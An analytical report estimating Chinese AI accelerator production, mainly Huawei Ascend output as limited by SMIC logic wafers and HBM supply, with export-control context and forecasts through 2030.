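A wafer takes months to process, and multipatterning adds to that time. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished Ascend. If logic wafers take about as long, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity also rises steadily, from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 at the end of 2026, about 555,000 wafers go into those chips. Multiplying the end-of-2026 figure by twelve gives 720,000, which is about 30 per cent too high.

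The delay also slows improvements in yield. Engineers raise yields by changing the process and checking the result, and a longer cycle lets them do this fewer times a year.

### Huawei's own factories

Counting only SMIC's wafers may miss a growing part of Chinese production. Patel and colleagues describe a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and runs, although some carry other companies' names. Huawei bought practically no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some reports they cite suggested that these factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026.

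There is little sign that this has happened. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips, and in August 2026 James still called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. But a foundry makes chips for other companies, so James's description does not rule out a Huawei factory that supplies only Huawei. The factories could add a lot to the total from 2027, but nobody has published a usable wafer count for them.

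### The dies that TSMC made

Many of the Ascend chips now in use have logic dies made by TSMC rather than in China. In 2024 Huawei got around the 2020 ban on its orders at TSMC by ordering through another company, Sophgo, and obtained about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, usable in both the 910B and the 910C. The two figures are consistent, because 2.9 million dies at a 70 per cent yield would require about 51,000 wafers, and $500 million would then work out to just under $10,000 per wafer, a normal price for that process.

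The physical evidence is consistent with this. Analysts who took apart a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown covers only the units opened, so it cannot establish TSMC's share of the dies in the whole production run, but shipment figures suggest that the share could have been very high. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips contain about two million dies, and making them would have taken 2.5 million if one package in five failed. Huawei could have met even the higher figure from TSMC dies alone, with some left over.

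Past Ascend shipments are therefore poor evidence of what SMIC can do. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. Epoch AI models the stockpile as used up during 2026. From 2027 at the latest, Huawei will need Chinese-made dies for nearly every Ascend, unless it finds another way to get dies from a foreign foundry.

Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made Huawei's data-centre processor, the Kunpeng 930, on its 5 nm process. They think Huawei also gets the switches that link its Ascend chips from TSMC, again through shell companies. If so, SMIC doesn't need to make those parts and can use more of its wafers for accelerators.

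### Closing the foundry route

A foundry can see the pattern it prints, but not how the customer will use the chip. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries had relied largely on customers' own statements and had trouble detecting false ones. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator unless they can show otherwise.

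The rule gave them three ways to do so. The designer could be a company that the US government had approved or authorised. Otherwise, the foundry could package the chip itself outside China and confirm that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging company could confirm the count. The count is hard to hide because it roughly follows from the process and the area of the die. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, a 910C die would have over 40 billion. The rule also required foundries to check and report on their customers. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that the government at the same time added 16 companies to its Entity List, whose members can receive American technology only under licence.

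The November 2026 rule deals mainly with computing power rented abroad, but it also leaves foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised. Which ways remain depends on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) says that the change sharply cuts back the fast track through approved packagers. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies in third countries. The change also slows business for Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers, which used the same track for legitimate customers.

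Honest designers can still apply for approval. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026, and applicants may count as authorised for 180 days after that date. Some designers can therefore count as authorised before the government has finished checking them. The rule does not affect dies that Huawei already has. Its effect on Chinese computing power depends on how many new orders would have been filled without it, and no public estimate of that number exists.

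### Equipment controls and Chinese lithography machines

SMIC's growth depends on machines it can still buy. ASML's NXT:1980, an older DUV model, can make 7 nm logic chips, and in 2025 ASML could still sell it to China, including to certain SMIC factories, according to Patel and colleagues. They also found that the Netherlands and Japan often matched new American controls about six months late, or never, and that Chinese firms used the time to order years' worth of equipment. Neither country had matching controls on re-exports, so a machine could reach China through a third country.

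The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed controls on the subsystems inside chipmaking machines and closer alignment with allies. Patel and colleagues welcomed both ideas but noted that suppliers in countries without these controls, such as the Swiss valve maker VAT, could keep shipping to China. None of the four main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November 2026 rule adds a control on chipmaking equipment.

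China is meanwhile replacing foreign chipmaking machines, with much more success in etching and deposition than in lithography. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which advanced chips require, for limited commercial use. It makes about five a year, compared with 130 at ASML, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

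Five machines a year would still matter if they worked as well as ASML's. If each 7 nm wafer needs 50 exposures, a machine that makes 200 exposures an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time could support about 2,000 wafers a month, and five could support about 10,000. That is half the growth that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. A new supplier's machines are unlikely to perform that well at first.

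Huawei is funding the lithography suppliers and helping to place their machines in factories, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). SMIC and Huawei are both testing the leading model, which the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng helped to develop. It uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Output may be hard to raise above five machines a year unless China can make equivalent lenses or keep obtaining German ones.

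China's EUV programme has further to go. Engineers completed a prototype in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines, according to a Reuters investigation cited by TrendForce (2025). The prototype generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by December 2025, and James described it the same way in August 2026. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. EUV machines focus light with mirrors because lenses absorb it, and only Zeiss can make mirrors that are precise enough, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*.

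Two announcements in October 2026 did not change that timetable. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). A start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts, which Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts three to five years from commercial use. ASML's production machines have sources of several hundred watts, and a weaker source takes proportionally longer to expose each wafer. Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) was also cautious about the official claims.

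Mass production would also come years after a first working chip. ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not use EUV in volume until about 2019. China may well go faster, since it can study finished machines and has hired former ASML engineers. But even at twice ASML's pace, a 2025 prototype would lead to volume production only after 2031, so a die count for this decade can exclude Chinese EUV.

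### Stacking dies with LogicFolding

Huawei's other way around the node limit is to stack dies. Its LogicFolding method splits a circuit between two stacked dies, so that some signals take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the silicon. The dies need far more connections than the solder bumps in a memory stack can provide, so factories use hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two surfaces directly.

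Huawei is trying LogicFolding in phones first. For its 2026 Kirin chip, it reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41 per cent less power and a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed. On its roadmap, density rises slowly from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers at Huawei's 2025 density would reach 310 million, so the jump requires a third layer, denser circuits or both. The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030.

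For a count of dies, stacking helps less than these densities suggest. A chip with two full layers uses twice as much silicon, so LogicFolding puts more transistors into a package but gets no more of them from a wafer. It may even waste some. If a factory bonds two whole wafers before it separates the dies, a good die can end up on a bad one:

*yield of a two-layer stack = (yield of one die)² × bonding yield*

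If bonding never fails, stacking two phone dies, each with a 70 per cent yield, gives 49 per cent working stacks. A 400 square millimetre die would give about 12 per cent, and an 800 square millimetre die less than 2 per cent. The factory can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it then has to place each die separately and very precisely. Heat is another obstacle, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend several hundred.

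China can buy most of the equipment for two-layer stacking. Epoch AI lists the bonding machines as free of export controls and the tools that fill vertical connections with metal as restricted, but that restriction matters more for stacks of three or more layers. Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonder in March 2026. Nvidia is likely to use stacked logic sooner, in its 2028 Feynman chips, with dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process.

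## Counting the memory and the finished chips

SMIC probably needs less than a third of its advanced capacity to make the logic dies for Huawei's 2026 accelerators. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. China produced almost none when the United States cut off foreign supply in December 2024, and Huawei has since relied on a stockpile, smuggled memory and a slower substitute.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could produce more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all of its leading-edge logic capacity, but only about 300,000 with the HBM they expected it to have. They also noted that in trade talks that year, China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

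### Why HBM is hard to make

The dies in an HBM stack are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers. CXMT makes plenty of ordinary DRAM. It ranked fourth in the world by DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with a 10 per cent share, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

To turn DRAM into HBM, a factory etches deep holes through the silicon and fills them with copper, so that signals can travel vertically. It grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper, and cuts it into dies. Then it bonds eight or twelve dies on top of each other. A single bad die or joint can ruin the stack, including all the good dies in it:

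*yield of a stack = (success rate per layer)<sup>number of layers</sup>*

Two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E, the generation of memory between HBM3 and HBM4, is usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the market leader. If all the losses came from stacking eight layers, each layer would be stacked successfully about 84 per cent of the time at CXMT and about 96 per cent at SK Hynix. At those rates, about 13 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would be usable at CXMT and 59 per cent at SK Hynix.

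This may explain why Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 GB of memory. Both versions have four stacks and the same bandwidth, so Epoch AI infers that the smaller one uses eight-layer stacks, which CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce.

The export controls cover only some of the equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT could not buy the best Korean bonding machines for HBM3, but older machines do the job more slowly at little extra cost, and Japanese suppliers still sold it tools for making the vertical connections. CXMT had also stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024. In September 2025 it lacked the tooling to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues considered that conversion inevitable, though well-designed controls could slow it.

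### The foreign stockpile

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million, seven million of them in the month between the announcement on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline on 31 December. Most were eight-layer HBM2E stacks of 16 GB. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for 1.6 million chips if none are lost in packaging.

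Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of packages work:

*13 million × 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 1.04 million Ascend 910Cs*

It then subtracts the memory used in the chips Huawei had already made by the end of 2025, which were 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 older 910Bs. A 910B needs half as much memory as a 910C, so together these chips used the same amount as 760,000 910Cs. That leaves enough memory for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026.

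The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either change it a lot. If Huawei got 70 per cent of the stacks, enough would be left for 150,000 chips, and if it got 90 per cent, enough for 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by the same ten percentage points has the same effect.

Any memory that Huawei smuggled in during 2025 would have left more of the stockpile for later. Epoch AI estimates that this saved enough memory for 150,000 910Cs, which raises the 2026 figure to 430,000, and projects that the stockpile will run out by the end of the year. The old HBM2E can't be used in the 950DT because the stacks are too small and too slow.

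### CXMT and XMC

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafer starts per month to HBM at the end of 2025, and forecasts 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes a five-month delay between wafer and chip. If capacity starts from zero at the end of 2024 and grows steadily between the year-end rates, about 106,000 wafers go into the chips that Huawei and its rivals finish in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 rate by twelve would instead give 360,000. Epoch AI calculates that the two timing adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

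Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Under these assumptions, Huawei would have enough memory for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each.

The yields Reuters reported provide a check on this figure. At four stacks per chip and an 80 per cent packaging yield, 240,000 chips need 1.2 million stacks. CXMT would have to make 1.4 million in total, or about 13 per wafer. If a wafer has room for 500 memory dies, it has enough for 62 eight-layer stacks, so about a fifth of the stacks would have to work, which is at the bottom of the reported range. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, which would support 300,000 950DTs on the same assumptions.

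The dates are harder to reconcile. In late October 2026, CXMT was sending out HBM3E samples and expected to begin limited production within two months, according to one of Reuters' sources. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could begin in 2027; risk production is the trial stage before that. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that as late as 25 November no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

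Memory wafers started in November cannot be inside chips finished in December. Huawei's first 950DTs therefore contain foreign memory, or there are far fewer of them than Epoch AI estimated, unless CXMT had been making the older HBM3 in quantity for months unnoticed. Even that would not fully explain the chips, since each stack in a 950DT has to deliver 1 TB/s and standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8. The figure of 240,000 now looks too high for 2026.

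### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative. It inferred the volume from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors, assuming a price of $15 per GB, and assumed that 80 per cent of the memory went to Huawei. The resulting estimate for 2026 is enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs.

The estimate depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per GB, at which a 24 GB stack costs $360. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker who said that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Epoch AI's price therefore fits 2025 well but could be far too low for late 2026. If the distributors' prices had risen as much as the broker's, the same revenue would represent less than a tenth as much memory, enough for about 7,000 chips. Their prices have probably risen less, and memory can also reach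 China through sellers whose accounts nobody has examined. Stan notes that the full extent of the trade is unclear.

### Slower memory in the 950PR

The 950PR avoids the HBM shortage, probably by using memory similar to LPDDR. Huawei reportedly plans 750,000 units for 2026, and Epoch AI thinks CXMT could supply the memory for them. At 128 GB each, these chips would contain 96 million GB, over four times as much as the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM.

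Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option in 2025 because they considered LPDDR unsuitable for serving leading language models on a large scale and for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which much of the time is spent generating answers. Selling the 950PR for prefill avoids part of this objection, but the objection still applies to training. The 950PR therefore adds more to Huawei's total output than to China's capacity to train models.

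The HBM shortage explains why Huawei makes so few 950DTs, but perhaps not why it stops at 750,000 950PRs. If only HBM were scarce, Huawei could make more 950PRs, yet their price has also risen, from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to over 80,000 in September, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Ordinary memory is also scarce worldwide, and Micron expects the market to stay tight beyond 2027, as 华尔街见闻 reported. Logic chip production may be another limit. Richard Yu of Huawei has said that China's advanced chipmaking capacity cannot meet the needs of both phones and AI chips, according to 罗夏 (2026) in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, on the Chinese site Huxiu.

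### Adding up 2026

Epoch AI combines the four sources of memory into a median estimate of 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR-like memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 | 43% |
| 910C | foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 | 39% |
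| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 | 14% |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 | 5% |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 | |

The figure of 0.79 for the 910C follows from the total of 880,000 and corresponds to an FP16 speed of about 780 trillion operations per second, slightly below the 800 trillion usually quoted. Using the higher speed would add only 1 per cent to the total.

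In the same model, Nvidia's 2026 output is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, and only 6 per cent even at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese HBM equal about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Without them, Huawei's total would fall by 14 per cent, to about 760,000 H100-equivalents. The doubts about CXMT's timing therefore matter less for the 2026 total than for later years, when the stockpile is gone.

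Training capacity is smaller than the total. Without the 950PRs, about 500,000 H100-equivalents remain, two thirds of them from 910Cs. Since a 910C counts for half as much in FP8, only about 330,000 are left for training in that format. DeepSeek also plans to use at least 160,000 of the 950DTs, half of the year's estimated production, to run its models.

### Other estimates

The table converts earlier forecasts for 2026 at the same rates:

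| Forecast | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 200,000–240,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s | 650,000 |
| Epoch AI, median | 1.5 million of three types | 880,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s | 1.3 million |

Patel and colleagues give a much lower figure than Epoch AI, but the two nearly agree about Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues left out LPDDR, which accounts for 750,000 of Epoch AI's chips. They also expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI's figure includes 430,000 chips that still use it or memory smuggled that year.

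Their own shipment figures show how the stockpile could have run out so early. If all the Ascends they count for 2024 and 2025 used stockpiled memory, Huawei's 80 per cent share of the stockpile would have had enough left for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. Epoch AI counts only the production of late 2024 and 2025 against the stockpile. The 910C was still on sale in 2026, but those chips could have been made earlier. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, that none were left.

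McGuire did not model memory. His median case for 2025, 400,000 chips, follows the highest public projections he had found, and his high case doubles it. He assumed steep growth in both cases, reaching two million 950s in 2027 in the median case and four million in the high case. The high case is deliberately generous and not a forecast of what Huawei will make.

In a September 2025 SemiAnalysis report, Patel and colleagues put the number of finished chips at 805,000 for 2025 and used 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. They described the widely reported figure of 200,000 as far from accurate. McGuire attributes a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but McGuire either used an older estimate or confused the two years. The 805,000 agrees with Epoch AI's 800,000 and is the better number for 2025.

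### What Huawei says about its sales

Huawei does not publish its Ascend output. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. This agreement supports the total but not the mix of chips, which determines how useful they are for training.

David Wang's September 2026 count of more than 1,000 systems offers a partial check on the number of 910Cs made. AsiaOne reported that the systems went to over 370 customers, but Wang did not say how many chips each contained. If they were all full-size CloudMatrix systems with 384 chips, they would contain about 384,000 910Cs, well within the 610,000 or more that Huawei made by the end of 2025.

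In October another rotating chairman, Eric Xu, went further, saying that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, based on the data Huawei could collect. 罗夏 notes that Huawei did not disclose the share or the method. The research firm IDC put Nvidia at 34 per cent and Huawei at 28 per cent of China's data-centre accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Xu spoke three months after that period ended, so his claim and IDC's figures could both be correct.

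Huawei's market share can rise without an increase in its output if Nvidia sells less. In the same remarks, Xu said Ascend supply fell far short of domestic demand. He urged suppliers to produce more and faster, and said Huawei had no plans yet for a full expansion abroad.

### Prices

Rising prices are some independent evidence of the shortage. The Straits Times reported that the price of the 950DT had risen 60 per cent. Reuters found a rise of 20 to 50 per cent within two months, depending on the contract, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). That is close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumed for an Nvidia B300. The price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 110,000.

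At the grey-market price of $4,000 per stack, the four HBM stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, over 40 per cent of the chip's selling price. According to the report that Stan summarises, Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. It would hardly need to do that if it had enough Chinese HBM. Higher prices also reflect strong demand, so they indicate that Ascends are scarce but can't be used to work out how many exist.

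### Cambricon and the other designers

Huawei competes for memory with several other Chinese chip designers, the strongest of which is Beijing-based Cambricon. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market. Cambricon's current flagship is the 590. The company has not formally launched its next chip, tentatively called the 690, but analysts at Guohai Securities say mass production began in early 2026. They say the 690 has two logic dies, an FP16 speed above 700 trillion operations per second and 196 GB of HBM3, according to 华尔街见闻.

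On those figures, a 690 has about 0.7 times the FP16 performance of an H100, slightly less than a 910C, and uses twice as much HBM as a 96 GB 950DT. Cambricon would need nearly 20 million GB of HBM to make 100,000 of its 690s. All the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM in 2026 would contain 23 million GB, so even moderate success for Cambricon could deprive Huawei of a lot of memory.

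Smaller designers face the same shortage. Cambricon is asking 20 to 30 per cent more for its 690 chip than two months before, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their prices about as much. Iluvatar has doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 units, partly by giving up chips it had meant to use itself, one source told Reuters. Huawei is ByteDance's largest domestic chip supplier, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also expanding production of their own chips.

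Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI computing power at 80 per cent. If that holds for 2026, all Chinese designers together produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Including the other designers changes an estimate of the national total by more than most of the corrections to Huawei's own figure. When HBM supply limits production, though, shifting memory from Huawei to Cambricon mostly changes each company's share of the total rather than the total itself.

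### After the stockpile, 2027 and 2028

Huawei's production of chips with HBM could shrink in 2027. On the SemiAnalysis schedule, 3.6 times as many CXMT wafers go into 2027 chips as into 2026 chips, but Epoch AI lowers Huawei's share of CXMT's output to 70 per cent. At unchanged yields, Huawei would get about 79 million GB of Chinese HBM, enough for 820,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs, or about 410,000 H100-equivalents. Its 2026 chips with HBM provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, most of which depend on foreign memory. CXMT would have to get a fifth more working memory out of each wafer to prevent a decline.

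Moving to the 960DT would make the shortage worse, because each 960DT needs three times as much memory as a 96 GB 950DT but is only twice as fast. The same 79 million GB would be enough for 960DTs equivalent to only about 280,000 H100s.

Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese HBM alone will support just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly a million Ascend 960s. That is about 1 per cent of what it expects from Nvidia. Huawei would get six times as many of China's HBM wafers as in 2026, but this explains only part of the increase in memory. The rest implies that each wafer would yield about twice as much usable HBM, through fewer defects, denser dies or both.

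The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Huawei's 2028 output (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's forecast | about 1 million |
| CXMT's expansion runs a year late | 0.5 million |
| Usable memory per wafer stays at the 2026 level | 0.5 million |
| Huawei gets 50 per cent of CXMT's HBM instead of 65 | 0.8 million |
| XMC makes no HBM | 0.9 million |
| Huawei puts 144 GB in each chip instead of 288 | 2 million |
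| Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply | 11 million |

CXMT's yield and speed of expansion matter far more than the guess about XMC. News from late 2026 makes a delay look likely. If CXMT is only now starting limited HBM3E production, it may well be a year behind the SemiAnalysis schedule.

The smuggling case is an upper bound. Epoch AI estimates that the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB, and calls smuggling that much implausible. At the broker's price of $4,000 per unit, it would cost at least $300 billion. Even with all that memory, Huawei would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

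Slower memory is a more realistic addition. Epoch AI saw no sign on Huawei's earlier roadmap that chips after the 950PR would use it. The newer roadmap includes the 960PR, which has a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. If the 960PR, like the 950PR, uses a substitute for HBM, Huawei could keep increasing its total output in 2027 and 2028 but still have few chips well suited to training.

### The optimistic case for 2030

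China could have much more HBM by 2030. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will triple its DRAM capacity and devote more than 30 per cent of it to HBM, compared with 9 per cent in 2026. CXMT would then make about ten times as many HBM wafers. XMC, JHICC and Swaysure may add more.

In its optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that China reaches two million DRAM wafer starts per month at the end of 2030 and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. That would be eighteen times the number of HBM wafers at the end of 2026. If Huawei made only the Ascend 980, it could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia's output in 2028 would still be about seven times as large, without counting any growth in 2029 and 2030.

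This forecast depends most on the number of wafers. Some estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month in 2030, which would lower the result to 8 to 13 million. If CXMT grew as Epoch AI's sources expect but the other companies contributed nothing, the result would be 6 to 9 million. Patel and colleagues made a more cautious forecast for CXMT of 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. If 30 per cent of those wafers were used for HBM, and other suppliers again contributed nothing, Huawei would make 3 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

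By comparison, the 980's specifications add little uncertainty. Epoch AI had to guess them, but the FP8 speed that Huawei has since announced is only a tenth lower than the guess implied, and the memory matches.

China might run short of logic dies before it could use all that HBM. The optimistic case requires 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s, and each needs ten to twelve dies of the 950's size if SMIC's transistors become only slightly denser. At the die yields assumed for 2026 and an 80 per cent packaging yield, Huawei would need 60,000 to 110,000 logic wafers a month. SMIC's entire advanced capacity is forecast to be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Better yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, but packaging a dozen logic dies with so much memory would probably increase packaging losses.

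### From memory to chip speed

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei's output on Chinese HBM into the amount of usable memory each company has and the computing power it builds around each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
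| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

In 2026 nearly the whole gap comes from the shortage of memory. By 2028 the two causes matter almost equally. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia that year, it would still produce only a ninth as much computing power.

Part of this shift is Huawei's choice. A 96 GB 950DT provides about 5.3 H100-equivalents per 1,000 GB of memory, and a 960DT only 3.5. Huawei could make more 960DTs by giving each one less memory. At 144 GB each, the 2028 memory supply would be enough for two million chips. SMIC would have to provide about 16,000 wafers a month at the yields assumed for 2026, which is within its forecast capacity. Each chip would hold less of a model, so developers would have to spread the model over more chips and move more data between them.

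Nvidia also has to choose between more memory per chip and more chips. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to make up most of Nvidia's production in 2028. Early reports put the chip's memory at 1,000 GB, but Nvidia is now considering as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce and expensive for American firms too. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. At 1,000 GB, the same supply of HBM would make about a quarter as many Rubin Ultras, and Nvidia's lead in 2028 would be closer to 25 times than 100 times.

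## Counting the Nvidia chips inside China

Chinese laboratories have trained their models mostly on foreign chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. Many of those chips still work, so a count of China's computing power has to include them as well as Huawei's output.

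Some Nvidia chips reached China through legal purchases before each ban, some under the H200 licences of 2026, and some through smuggling. Company accounts document the legal purchases fairly well. The evidence on smuggled chips comes from court cases and journalists, and the highest plausible total is more than five times the lowest.

### Chips bought before each ban

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to count China's legal purchases of each chip model. The count includes chips from AMD, Nvidia's smaller American rival.

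| Chip | Sales ended | Chips | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | October 2022 | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 1 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | April 2025 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 22,000 |
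| All | | 1,966,000 | | 463,000 |

ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for the total is 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100. Nvidia sold it worldwide, so the Chinese share is a guess, whereas the later models were designed only for China. Epoch AI puts legal H20 imports at almost $18 billion, which works out to a plausible $12,000 per chip.

The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the computing power. It reads memory at 4 TB/s, faster than an H100, so the 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s for generating answers. The A100s, A800s and H800s matter more for training. Together they provide about 217,000 H100-equivalents, or 167,000 for a laboratory that trains in FP8, because the A100 and A800 have no FP8 hardware.

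The United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but Beijing then restricted imports. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. That is roughly 4,000 chips, too few to change the total much.

### From H200 licences to deliveries

The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has larger, faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. It has over six times the processing power of the H20, as McGuire notes. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had to route the chips from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

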